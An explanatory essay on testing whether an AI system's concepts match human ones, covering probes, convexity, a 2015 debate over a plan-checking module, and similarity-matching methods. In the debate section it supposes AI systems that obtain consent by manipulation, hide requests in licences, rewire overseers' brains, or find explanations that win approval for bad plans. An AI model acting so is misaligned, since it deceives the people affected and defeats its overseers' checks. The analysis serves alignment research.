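# Checking that an AI system's concepts match human ones without interpreting its whole concept space

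## What a concept space is, and what it means for two to match

A concept is a way of sorting things. Someone who has the concept of a chair can tell chairs from tables, can see that a stool is almost a chair, and can act on the difference. A concept space is the set of concepts a person or an AI system uses, together with how those concepts resemble and depend on one another. AI systems that learn from data form their concepts during training, without anyone specifying them, and some of these resemble human concepts closely enough that people give them the same names. A designer who wants to rely on the resemblance has to check it, preferably without first working out everything else the system represents.

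### Points, regions and directions

*Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation* (Gärdenfors, 2004) describes human concepts geometrically. Each object is a point with one coordinate for each "quality dimension", such as temperature, weight, brightness or pitch, and the closer two points are, the more alike the objects seem. A natural concept is a convex region: if two points are in it, so is every point between them. For example, two frequencies in the sound of a voice are generally enough to identify a vowel, and each American English vowel fills a convex region on a plot of those frequencies.

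Gärdenfors regards convexity as a necessary condition on natural concepts, though perhaps not a sufficient one. He concedes that researchers know the underlying dimensions almost only for perception, and nobody has mapped them for an abstract concept such as fairness. His account of learning does apply to abstract concepts. In it, a learner may draw new borders in a familiar space but often has to acquire a new dimension first. For example, small children confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the container, and only at about five do they represent the two separately.

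While processing an input, a neural network computes internal lists of numbers called activations. An activation with 768 numbers is a point in a space of 768 dimensions. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* defines the representation of "dog", in both brains and networks, as the set of points that encode pictures of dogs.

Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, tested whether these sets are convex in networks too. They took pairs of inputs that a network put in the same class, computed ten evenly spaced points between the two activations, and fed each point through the remaining layers to see whether the predicted class stayed the same. They found approximate convexity in models of images, audio, text, human movement and medical scans. Only the earlier layers are a real test, because the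 final layer of such a classifier produces convex regions by construction. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, later found a correlation between convexity and agreement with human judgements in vision models. That is encouraging, but a perfectly convex region can still have its border in the wrong place.

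Many researchers prefer to think of a concept as a direction in the space, so that an activation is a sum of concepts. In a toy example from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), "dogs" is the vector [2.0, −0.3], "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], and the activation for "dogs jump" is their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. The claim that networks work this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples to its strong form, in which every concept is a direction: some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and the numbers they add as points on a spiral.

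The same survey describes an experiment on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read one concept from a network's activations, to tell black stones from white ones. These probes were right 62 to 75 per cent of the time, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" were right 99 per cent of the time. The network did represent the board, but it distinguished stones by player rather than by colour, which researchers had tried first. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about how a network represents something is well defined only relative to a particular model, a place inside it, a definition of the concept and a set of test data.

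A system's ontology is the full set of things, properties and relations it uses to model the world. A large network's ontology is probably enormous. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) describes the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, under which a network can hold far more concepts than it has dimensions if it gives them nearly perpendicular directions and uses only a few at a time. Many of these concepts may have no human name. In *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023), the interpretability researcher Been Kim draws human and machine concepts as two circles that only partly overlap, and she points out that translation is hard even between people. Her example is the Korean *jeong*, a non-romantic attachment somewhere between liking and loving that takes time to grow. She says she would have to tell an outsider a lot about Korean culture to explain it properly. If machine concepts are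 like *jeong*, checking one of them may involve many others.

### Four senses of "match"

People distinguish giving someone a choice from forcing her. This distinction, which comes from a 2015 discussion of how to check an AI system's concepts, makes a good test case because the system and people can agree on many cases before they disagree. Suppose a system applies a concept where people would say "she chose this", but the concept tracks only whether the person said yes. On 1,000 ordinary cases, the system and a panel of people give the same verdicts. Both classify a customer who accepts a quote for a new roof as having chosen it, and a tenant removed by bailiffs while shouting at them to stop as having been forced out. They disagree when someone obtains the yes by manipulation, such as by lying about the alternatives or pressing a confused person until she gives in. People then deny that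 she had a real choice, but the system's concept still applies.

Write *h(x)* for the human verdict on a case *x* and *m(x)* for the system's. Whether the two concepts "match" depends on which of four things one means:

- The verdicts agree on the tested cases: *h(x) = m(x)* for each of the 1,000.
- The verdicts agree on all cases that could arise, tested or not.
- The system's concept stands in the same relations to other concepts as the human one does.
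- The system's concept plays the same role in decisions.

The first holds in the example by assumption. Establishing it requires only the system's outputs and human labels that the checker trusts, so this is the most common kind of evidence.

A single manipulated yes refutes the second. No number of agreements proves it unless the checker has some reason to believe that the tested cases vary everything on which either concept might depend. No case in this sample had a manipulated yes, so "said yes" and "said yes without being manipulated" gave the same verdict every time. A reason to believe that the cases vary enough has to come from outside the list of verdicts, for instance from knowing how the system computes *m* or what it learned from.

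Comparing relations between concepts gives a mixed result, which depends on which concepts the checker includes. The evidence is either similarity judgements from people and from the system, or distances among the system's activations. If the checker compares the concept only with agreeing, refusing, signing and evicting, its distances from them may look thoroughly human. The likeness should break down once deception and manipulation are included, because for people, whether someone chose depends on how the other party got her to agree, and the system's concept has no such dependence.

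A designer mostly cares about the role a concept plays in decisions. Suppose the designer has built the system to avoid forcing people. In ordinary cases its concept works, because the system holds back when a person says no. The concept fails in cases of manipulation, and the damage can be greater than a list of wrong verdicts would suggest. A system that needs a person to say yes before it can pursue its goals can get that yes by deceit, and the result passes its own test. Its actions would then create cases where its concept differs from the human one, however rare those cases were before.

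A checker has to intervene in a system to establish that a concept plays the same role there as in people. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates two findings: a simple probe can read a concept from the activations, and pushing the activations along a certain direction changes what the model does. Only the second finding bears on role. In the best-known demonstration, researchers amplified a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's text turned towards the bridge. A system might classify every possible case of choice and force exactly as people do but ignore the classification when it acts, in which case it would match in the second sense and fail in the fourth.

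Gärdenfors's picture suggests that two different faults could produce the same wrong verdicts on choice and force. The system may lack any dimension for how a person came to agree, as a small child lacks one for volume. Or it may represent manipulation well, and use it when sorting fraud reports, but leave it out of its concept of choice. The designer could fix the second fault by moving the concept's border, but fixing the first requires adding the missing dimension. The verdicts would be identical in both cases, though a probe for manipulation might tell them apart.

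### Why a mismatch matters

Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can try to align their values. One of their examples is a child who lacks the concept of volume. An adult pours equal amounts of juice into a short, stout glass and a tall, thin one. The child watches but still believes that the tall glass holds more, so the two will quarrel about the juice even if both want the shares to be fair. Another example is a classifier that learned to attach the word "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. Its label was right whenever there was snow behind the wolf, much as the system above is right whenever nobody has tampered with the yes.

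*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment that measured how such a misreading affects an attempt to learn someone's values. It studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what a person wants by watching her act. In the paper's example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food place. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that can be reached only through another building. Alice does not know that this building is unlocked, so she buys fast food. A program that assumes she knows the whole map concludes that she prefers fast food.

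The standard method scores each hypothesis *R* about her values by how well it explains her path *ζ*:

P(*R* | *ζ*) ∝ P(*ζ* | *R*) P(*R*)

It takes the true map for granted. The alternative infers her values together with *T̃*, the map as she conceives it:

P(*R*, *T̃* | *ζ*) ∝ P(*ζ* | *R*, *T̃*) P(*R*, *T̃*)

In the hardest simulation, a walker preferred a pink goal but did not notice the shortcuts, so she reached it in only one of three mazes. The standard method inferred with confidence that she preferred the yellow goal, while the joint method correctly inferred that she preferred the pink one. Of 100 people who watched the same paths, 70 per cent identified her preference correctly, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the three easier scenarios.

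The paper also bounds the loss in performance that comes from ignoring the difference between the two maps. The loss can be no larger than

γ |*R*|ₘₐₓ / (1 − γ)² × (the largest difference between the true map and the person's)

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on future rewards and |*R*|ₘₐₓ is the largest reward. At γ = 0.9 the factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 90, and at 0.99 it is 9,900. Actual losses may lie well below the bound, but a small conceptual difference leaves room for a large error when the program plans far ahead.

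The joint method succeeded without a full account of Alice's mind. It needed only one fact, whether she counts certain buildings as passable. But the experimenters had built that possibility into the program, so it didn't have to find the relevant feature itself. They acknowledge that in real settings, people's concepts might depend on countless more features.

### What a checker must understand, and what it can see

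The question is how much of a system's ontology and workings a checker must understand, at a minimum, before asserting that the system has a match for a given human concept, in one of the four senses and over a stated range of cases. This question rarely comes up between people because they have similar bodies, similar experience and a common language. *Concept Alignment* argues that, for this reason, the standard of proof must be higher for an AI system than for another person.

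The answer also depends on the checker's access to the system, which comes in roughly three kinds. Nearly every checker can see the system's outputs, meaning its answers and actions. Outputs can settle whether the system matches in the first sense, and can show that it doesn't match in the second. The common method of training a model on human ratings of its behaviour also works on outputs, and *Concept Alignment* points out that nobody knows exactly how this training changes the model's concepts, or whether it makes those concepts more human-like.

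A checker with access to activations can compare distances, train probes and intervene, but the results of each method need careful interpretation. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn researchers to think carefully about what they can conclude from the mere presence of information in a network. A search can also miss a concept that is present. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, a study of a chess-playing system, looked only for concepts stored as directions and acknowledges that it may have missed others.

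Another source of evidence is the training process, which consists of the data, the objective, and the intermediate versions of the network. Developers have access to these, but outsiders mostly do not. In the example of choice and force, this evidence might take the least work to gather. If the training records contain no cases where someone got a yes by manipulation, the checker knows to try such cases next, before looking at any activations.

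## The 2015 proposal of a checking module, and the objections to it

The example of choice and force comes from a dispute over how much designers need to know about an AI system's concepts before they let it act. The dispute grew out of a paper on machine motivation, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014), which set out to refute stories in which a very intelligent machine pursues a well-meant goal and causes a disaster. Loosemore, then at Wells College in New York State, contributed the paper to a symposium at Stanford University that March. Loosemore then expanded the argument in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, written for the discussion forum LessWrong, where it drew a long thread of comments in 2015.

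In the title story, a machine that must maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip. In another story, by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, engineers train a neural network to recognise smiling human faces and build a superintelligent system around it, and the system fills the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces. Yudkowsky worried about where the border of a learned concept falls. A million labelled pictures may include no molecular smiley, so they don't ensure that the simplest border around the smiling faces excludes one.

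Bill Hibbard, who was debating Yudkowsky, objected that a machine clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a tiny smiley from a human face. It probably could, but its goal could still depend on a concept that leaves out that distinction.

### A check on plans

Loosemore's remedy is a component called the checking code, which compares the system's plans with the programmers' stated intentions and intervenes at any hint of a mismatch. Yudkowsky had considered something similar and liked the idea, but he warned that a system whose goal is to satisfy its programmers might satisfy them most fully by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why a system that must check with its programmers before acting would rewire their brains without asking first. He argued that it would do so only if it ranked efficiency above checking, which a designer can easily prevent. In the 2015 version, the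 checking code makes the final decision on every plan.

In the comments he described how the check would run:

1. The system asks itself whether a plan gives people choices or forces something on them.
2. If the plan forces them, the system asks a sample of people how they feel about it. It also has a model of people, from which it can predict their reactions.
3. At the first hint of an objection, it reviews the plan seriously and asks everyone on the planet.
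4. If anyone objects, it does not force anyone to go through with the plan.

A plan too obscure for even the experts to follow would fail as well, because people could refuse it as a precaution.

The check compares plans with opinions. No step compares the system's concepts with human ones, and Loosemore did not propose the procedure for that purpose. Later in the thread, another commenter suggested that "checking modules" might match up the concepts themselves.

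The procedure still depends on the system's concepts, starting with the first step, in which the system classifies the plan using its own concept of force. If it had the faulty concept of choice described earlier, it would count a yes obtained by lying as a choice and would have no reason to ask anyone about the plan. The second step offers some protection, because a predicted objection is enough to start a review. But deceived people often don't object, so a system that predicts their reactions accurately will often predict no objection.

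Another commenter asked when the system would consult people. It can't ask before every small movement of a robot arm, and if it acts first and asks afterwards, the damage from a single bad plan may be irreversible. So it needs a way to recognise which plans are serious enough to raise. Loosemore agreed, and said the system would draw on the kind of background knowledge that would let an articulate person write a massive book on the question.

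Treating what people say as decisive was also a problem. One commenter imagined a system that is ordered to obtain consent and hides the request in software licences, which people accept without reading. The same commenter asked whether a police robot should let criminals go because they ask it to. If it shouldn't, the veto needs a rule about whose objections count, and that rule will use more concepts that might not match human ones.

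### Why the concepts might look after themselves

Loosemore divided AI designs into two classes. In one, "Canonical Logical AI", each basic element stands for something definite in the world, and logical rules combine the elements into statements. A system of explicit goals then selects actions by their expected utility, a measure of how good their results are likely to be. He blamed the disaster stories on the assumption that every future AI system would be of this kind.

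His alternative was "swarm relaxation", in which an individual element may have no clear meaning. Very many weak constraints connect the elements, which keep changing state to satisfy as many constraints as they can. The system's goals also consist of many weak constraints, so no single faulty goal statement can send it astray. Loosemore's working example was the human mind, about seven billion of which existed, while nobody had built a general-purpose logical AI. In the comments, he also allowed a very broad sense of "swarm relaxation" that covers every kind of neural network.

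Such a system is hard to inspect because nobody can tell what a single element means. Loosemore therefore looked to the constraints for another reason to trust its concepts. On his account, a concept is a large cluster of weak constraints that tie it to other concepts. Manipulation, for example, involves deliberate deception, which is connected with harm, and harm is connected with unfriendliness. A system with all these connections would group manipulation with force even if no designer had thought of the case.

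He said that when two systems' concepts overlap but don't coincide, one can form another concept that includes both as special cases and translates between them. He also expected systems built on weak constraints to converge on the same meanings, so that no "gotcha" case would remain to surprise people who thought they had matched two concepts. He told his critic that nobody would therefore need to understand the system's concept space "too much", provided that people and the system both rely on masses of weak constraints and their meanings do converge.

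Researchers have since measured how alike the representations in different networks are, but the evidence for convergence in the thread was weak. Loosemore cited the interactive activation model, an early program that recognised words using only weak constraints and, he said, did it better than any program written as a sequence of steps. This suggests that such systems cope well with noise, but it has little bearing on whether two of them would agree on what counts as a "choice". The similarity of concepts among seven billion people is better evidence of convergence, but people share bodies and languages of a kind that a machine may lack.

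Loosemore also argued that a logical AI would turn itself into a swarm. In his view, an intelligent machine knows that its reasoning can fail, so it would contradict itself if it treated its conclusions as beyond doubt while every human protested. It would redesign itself to remove the contradiction. The main critic in the thread replied that Loosemore was confusing doubt about facts with doubt about goals. A system can be unsure of everything it believes about the world and still have a fixed final goal. Unlike most errors of reasoning, a wrong goal doesn't make the system less effective. The critic seems to be right on this point.

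### The critic's case

The critic granted that the check would work if someone could explain plans to programmers well enough that the programmers approved only acceptable ones, but thought that explaining them was most of the problem. The system will probably not divide the world as people do, so it must learn the human concept space and then translate its own picture of the situation into it.

The critic called this task "FAI-complete" (FAI stands for friendly AI), because anyone who could do it could also learn the human concept of "good" and look for possible worlds that fit it. The designers would therefore have to solve the whole problem of making AI friendly to build this one safeguard.

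Loosemore had said that people would simply ask questions about a plan. The critic asked what language they would use. If people ask in English, the system must already be able to translate its concepts into theirs before it can answer. If they use a more technical language, they must be able to inspect and understand the system's concept space themselves. The critic expected this to be very difficult with deep learning and perhaps easier with probabilistic programs, whose parts people can read. Language models have since learned to discuss plans in fluent English, so everyday translation has proved easier than the label "FAI-complete" would suggest. This doesn't resolve the critic's worry about unusual cases, because a translation that works well in conversation can still be wrong in cases where the two concepts differ.

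Designers also have to find the right concept before they can build it into the system's decisions. People have a good idea of what it means to give someone a choice, and they count manipulation as force even when the manipulator uses only text. The system's concept space may contain the same distinction, but it may also contain others that look very similar on many examples and differ in important ways. The two concepts of choice that agreed on every roof quote and eviction are an example.

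The critic also saw a danger in using approval as the test. If the system searches for a plan that people will say they understand after hearing it explained, a powerful search will tend to find explanations that win approval for bad plans, because people are easy to manipulate. To prevent this, the system must distinguish between making a plan good and making people think it is good. It may well have a concept for that distinction, but someone would have to find that concept too.

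The critic thought too many gaps remained for anyone to rely on such checks yet, but did not conclude that they must fail. They might work in limited domains, and designers could develop them alongside methods that look inside the system, so as not to depend on either alone.

### Raising the system from infancy

Loosemore compared the critic's fear to an encounter with an unfamiliar culture. Visitors find a verb that seems to mean "cook", since it covers rice, bread, meat and even brewing tea. Then they hear people use it for carving initials on a tree and smashing someone's head with a rock, and the speakers insist that it is all the same concept. He called this "alien semantics". He said that, on some theories of meaning, the idea of two concept spaces that nobody could ever reconcile is incoherent, not just unlikely.

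He also thought the critic had the order of work wrong. Designers would develop the system from a "baby state" to adulthood, keeping its motivation in step all the way and looking for deviations, rather than build a finished system with unknown concepts and translate them afterwards. In his view, a swarm system would not follow a rule to search for plans that people will say they understand. Such a rule amounts to a way of deceiving people, and it would conflict with the vast number of constraints that make up friendliness.

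People who watch a system as it develops can correct a faulty concept before much else depends on it, but they still need a way to recognise that the concept is faulty. A young system that has never been in a position to deceive anyone will behave the same with either concept of choice. The difference will appear only when the system is more capable and harder to correct.

Loosemore made inconsistent claims about what could be proved. He first said that in a system of weak constraints, the effect of ever smaller groups of concepts is guaranteed to shrink to zero, as it does for ever smaller groups of molecules in a gas. In a later reply he said that mathematical guarantees of correct behaviour are impossible for such systems, although they may be far more reliable than any system that has such guarantees. When someone asked for the mathematics behind the "no gotcha" claim, he answered that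 he was working on a proof in the style of statistical mechanics but could not yet complete it.

The critic preferred to rely on statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a rule learned from examples will perform. The theory provides guarantees against certain kinds of overfitting, in which a system fits its examples too closely, but not about new and unusual cases. The critic admitted that the theory is too pessimistic but knew of no more optimistic theory to trust. If a system's concepts stayed intact through many changes in context, that experience would be some reason to expect them to survive the next change.

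### Independent errors and shared ones

The critic understood Loosemore's argument to be that a concept made of many weak constraints goes wrong only if many of them go wrong at once, which is unlikely if their errors are independent. The critic doubted that the errors are independent. Loosemore agreed that this was the heart of their disagreement, but maintained that the constraints in such a system are small and extremely independent, so a badly inconsistent belief would be unlikely to last.

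A calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a concept consists of 100 constraints and gives the wrong verdict when more than half of them fail. If each fails with probability 0.1, independently of the rest, the probability of a wrong verdict is

P(at least 51 failures) = Σ C(100, *k*) × 0.1*ᵏ* × 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻*ᵏ*, summed from *k* = 51 to 100, ≈ 6 × 10⁻²⁵

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* constraints out of 100. A system that had judged one new case every second since the Big Bang would have had less than one chance in a million of making even one mistake.

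If there is also a 0.01 probability that a common cause corrupts all the constraints together, the risk is at least 0.01, which is more than 10²² times as high as it would be without the common cause. Extra constraints can't bring the risk below 0.01, because the common cause would corrupt 10,000 of them as surely as 100.

The common cause can also be much milder. Suppose it only raises each constraint's chance of failing from 0.1 to 0.6. When it is present, a majority fails about 97 per cent of the time, so the overall risk is still close to 0.01. A checker who tested the constraints one at a time would see each fail in 10.5 per cent of cases instead of 10, and would probably not notice the difference.

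The constraints that should pull a manipulated yes towards force connect choice with lying, pressure and what the person understood. If the system learned about choice only from records in which nobody lied or applied pressure, all these connections will be weak or missing for the same reason. Loosemore could reasonably answer that a system with wide experience learns about deception from many sources, so one gap in its records would not remove every connection. A checker could investigate this by looking at what the system learned from. But it has to be shown for each system, and researchers have since measured correlated errors in present models.

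The settling process may itself make errors worse. Elements in a swarm system adjust to one another, so a single error tends to be corrected by its neighbours. But if most of the neighbours share the error, the same adjustment works against the few correct connections, and the system settles into a consistent mistake.

The commenter who spoke of checking modules found it reassuring that people might match concept spaces without gotchas, provided the modules contained suitably matched concepts. The comment ends, "If. And if no other errors are made." A system might use "force" exactly as people do and still be wrong about what a plan will do. People would then approve the plan based on a description that uses their concepts correctly but gets the consequences wrong.

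## The view that comparing similarity structures is enough

If Loosemore was right that systems built from many weak constraints converge on the same meanings, a checker may not need to interpret anything inside the system. The checker could make a table of the distances between the system's concepts, called a similarity structure, then make the same table for people and see whether the two match.

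In its strongest form, the view is that a concept has no content apart from its relations to other concepts. "Dog" is whatever lies very close to "wolf", a little further from "cat" and a long way from "invoice". Two concept spaces with the same shape then contain the same concepts, and the shape alone determines which concept in one corresponds to which in the other, so no labels are needed. Checking would then take much less work, because distances between activations are easy to compute even when nobody knows what any single activation means. With a thousand concepts, two unrelated systems would have to agree on 499,500 distances to pass the check by accident, which is very unlikely.

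### From positions to distances

Philosophers argued about this idea when neural networks were still small. Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in the space of a network's activations, so two people share a concept if it has a similar position in each person's space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that positions can be compared only within one space. Two networks with different numbers of units have different axes, and saying that an axis in one means the same as an axis in the other already requires a way to compare meanings.

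Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell replied by comparing distances between points instead of positions on axes. They trained small networks to classify colours, with different input codes and numbers of internal units, and measured the distances between colours inside each network. A distance is a single number however many axes the space has, so it can be compared between networks of different sizes. The networks' distances were strongly correlated, so the comparison that Fodor and Lepore thought impossible could at least be carried out.

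A 2015 LessWrong post proposed a similar comparison between people and AI systems. Its author was responding to the worry that a system told to "stay within this lead box" might learn some alien version of the instruction. The post began with word embeddings, in which a program represents each word as a list of numbers learned from the sentences the word occurs in. In some embeddings, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", although nobody told the program about gender. The author conceded that this is weak evidence about AI systems in general, because a program that learns from human sentences is more or less learning the human representation of the world.

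The proposed test would go further. Researchers would record a person's brain activity while she thinks of a cat, record the AI system's activations for the same concept, and plot both in a shared space. If they could use the human pattern for "cat" to find the AI system's pattern for "cat", and do the same for other concepts, the person and the AI system would probably have very similar concept systems.

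Some evidence suggested that this works between people. In one brain-scanning experiment, participants saw the names of tools and dwellings and also line drawings of them. Researchers trained a classifier on all but one participant's responses to the words, then used it to classify the remaining participant's responses to the drawings. It reliably distinguished tools from dwellings for 8 of the 12 participants. This is impressive because both the person and the type of stimulus had changed, but the distinction is very coarse.

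The author also suggested training a system so that a classifier trained on human brain data could find the right clusters of concepts in its internal representations. This might produce more human-like concepts, but the classifier would then be a poor test of success, since the system would have been trained to pass it.

### How the comparisons work

Most methods assume that the checker already knows which item in one system corresponds to which item in the other. The simplest is representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience. Let *D*ᵢⱼ be the distance between items *i* and *j* in one system and *D′*ᵢⱼ the distance between the same two items in the other. The score is the correlation between the two lists of distances:

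RSA = corr(*D*ᵢⱼ, *D′*ᵢⱼ), over all pairs with *i* < *j*

A score of 1 means that the distances rise and fall together perfectly, and a score near 0 means that they are unrelated.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses products of activations. For each pair of items, the checker subtracts the average activation from both, multiplies the results number by number and adds up the products. The total is large when the two activations differ from the average in the same direction. If *K* and *K′* are the tables of these totals for the two systems, then

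CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ *K′*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *K′*ᵢⱼ²)

The score is 1 when one table is a multiple of the other. Rotating a system's activations or scaling them all by the same factor doesn't change the score, which is desirable because neither operation changes their shape.

Both of these methods pool every pair of items, so a few large contrasts, such as animals against vehicles, can account for most of the score. Nearest-neighbour overlap considers only the items close to each other. If *N*ₖ(*i*) is the set of the *k* items nearest to *i* in one system and *N′*ₖ(*i*) is the same set in the other, then for *n* items

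overlap = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*N*ₖ(*i*) ∩ *N′*ₖ(*i*)| / *k*

With *k* = 10, an overlap of 0.3 means that, on average, three of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both systems.

None of these scores tests whether shape alone identifies a concept, because the checker has supplied the pairing. Gromov-Wasserstein matching looks for the pairing using only the distances within each system. Suppose that one system has concepts A, B and C, with distances AB = 1, BC = 2 and AC = 3. Another has x, y and z, with xz = 1, xy = 2 and yz = 3. B is at distances 1 and 2 from the other concepts in its system, and only x has the same distances in the other system, so x matches B. Then z matches A, y matches C, and the remaining distances agree, since yz = AC = 3. No other pairing fits. If all three distances were equal in both systems, all six possible pairings would fit and the method could not choose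 between them.

Real distances never fit perfectly, so the method looks for the pairing with the smallest total discrepancy:

GWD = min over Γ of Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D′*ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ, summed over *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*

Here Γᵢₖ is the weight the pairing gives to matching item *i* in one system with item *k* in the other. In the example, the correct pairing has a discrepancy of zero. If each item has a third of the weight, pairing x with A, y with B and z with C gives a discrepancy of 4/3. A representational similarity analysis using this wrong pairing would give a correlation of −0.5, even though the two shapes are identical.

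Three items can be paired in only six ways, but 93 items can be paired in more than 10¹⁴⁴ ways, too many for a program to try. Instead, the program starts from many random guesses, improves each one step by step and keeps the result with the smallest discrepancy, which may not be the best possible pairing.

### How much information the shape contains

Whether real concepts have distinctive enough relations for this to work is an empirical question. Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, approached it by considering how children learn the names of hundreds of objects with little explicit teaching. They built separate embeddings from collections of text, images and sounds. For the concepts that two embeddings shared, such as a dog represented by a word in one and an image in the other, they generated up to 10,000 pairings at each level of accuracy.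 They scored each pairing by the correlation it produced between the two tables of similarities.

If similarity structure is informative, pairings with more correct matches should get higher scores. They did, and more reliably with more concepts. For text and images, the correlation between accuracy and score rose from 0.16 with 10 concepts to 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. This supports the similarity view, because adding concepts makes the problem easier. Adding a third embedding also helped, especially with few concepts.

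Even so, the best-scoring pairing was not always the correct one. Roads and Love give the example of a text embedding in which "fox" and "rabbit" have changed places. Maximising the score would then match the word "fox" with pictures of rabbits. They also found that swapping two concepts from different groups, such as a pear and a violin, lowered the score by 1.31 per cent on average, while swapping two from the same group, such as a pear and an apple, lowered it by only 0.16 per cent. The concept of choice that ignores manipulation is at least as close to the human one as an apple is to a pear, so substituting it might barely change the score of a large concept space.

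The experiment measured how much information the shape contains, which is easier than finding the correct pairing from scratch. Roads and Love acknowledge that most of their analysis used embeddings built from data in which people had already labelled what was in the pictures. Some of the shared structure may therefore come from the labelling rather than from the world that the pictures and texts depict. The experiment did not use people's own similarity judgements.

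### Comparisons between people and models

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, used ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. Participants had rated how similar pairs of colours looked, on a scale from 0 to 7, for a set of 93 colours. The researchers asked the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the same ratings, giving each colour only as a HEX code, the string of characters web designers use to specify a colour. As a baseline, they calculated distances between the colours in RGB and LAB, two standard systems of colour coordinates.

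They first correlated each table with the average table for people with typical vision. They then hid the colour names and used Gromov-Wasserstein matching to pair the colours across the two tables. Guessing would match about one colour correctly.

| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation | Colours matched, of 93 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 |
| LAB coordinates | 0.71 | 4 |
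| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| RGB coordinates | 0.60 | 5 |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7 |

LAB is almost as human-like as GPT-4 when measured by correlation, but the two are at opposite ends of the scale when measured by matching. LAB's distances are not close enough to the human ones to identify individual colours, though a checker who saw only its correlation of 0.71 would reasonably conclude that it has much the same structure as human colour vision.

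The 85 matches are the best evidence for the similarity view from a comparison with people. Nearly every colour could be identified from its relations to the others in GPT-4's ratings, and a version of GPT-4 that saw patches of colour gave similar results. But the study compared answers rather than activations. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of human writing about colour, so its ratings may reflect what it learned about human judgements without showing how it would use colour in a decision.

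A failed match is harder to interpret. People with red-green colour blindness failed to match people with typical vision on 86 of the 93 colours, although the two groups discuss colours every day and mostly understand each other. A system that failed the same test might likewise have concepts close enough to human ones for many purposes.

Colours are unusually simple because they vary along a few well-understood dimensions. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, applied the same method to 1,854 everyday objects. The human data came from 4.7 million judgements in which people chose the odd one out of three pictures. The researchers turned these judgements into a table of distances between the objects and compared it with tables from the final layers of 27 vision models.

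Correlation hardly distinguished the models. Most of those trained on labelled pictures scored about 0.4, as did several trained on unlabelled ones. CLIP-type models, which learn to match pictures with captions, scored about 0.5. Gromov-Wasserstein matching distinguished the models much more clearly. The best CLIP model matched 26.2 per cent of the objects correctly, while no model trained without labels or captions did better than chance. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that the fine structure of human object concepts depends on information from language.

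They also counted how often an object landed in the right category, such as food or furniture, even if it was matched to the wrong object. The best CLIP models got the category right for about half of the objects, compared with about 15 per cent by chance. The best of the 27 models matched the human concepts closely enough to identify one object in four. That is far above the chance rate of about one in 1,854, but it would be a poor basis for certifying any particular concept.

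With the pairing that had the smallest discrepancy, most of the models trained with labels or captions did no better than chance. Most reached about 10 per cent only when the researchers ran the search 500 times and selected the pairing that matched the most objects correctly. The researchers could do this because they knew the correct matches, but a checker who compares only similarity structures would have to choose the pairing by its discrepancy.

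### Translation between models without paired examples

Gromov-Wasserstein matching may give a poor result because the search missed information that the shape does contain. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest case in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They worked with text-embedding models, which turn passages into lists of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Different models usually produce incompatible lists. They wanted to translate one model's lists into another's without having both models' lists for any passage.

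Their method, vec2vec, sends each list through a network with three parts. An adapter converts it into a shared space, a common core processes it there, and another adapter converts it into the target model's format. No example shows the network a correct translation. Training pushes it to meet four conditions instead:

- A second network, trained to spot fakes, should be unable to tell translated lists from real ones.
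- A list translated into the other format and back should return to where it started.
- A list that passes through the shared space and returns to its own format should come out almost unchanged.
- Passages that were close together before translation should be close together afterwards, and likewise for passages that were far apart.

The researchers trained it on a million passages for each model, with no passage in common. They then translated new passages and compared each result with 8,192 real lists from the target model. The nearest list was the right one in 82 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the pair of models. Gromov-Wasserstein matching had an easier task, because it received the set of correct answers in shuffled order. On the pairs of models with the least compatible lists, it almost never put the right answer first, and its average ranking of the right answer was between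 about 2,660th and 3,890th, compared with around 4,096th for random guessing. A standard method for comparing shapes therefore found almost none of the information needed for a translation, although the shape contained nearly all of it.

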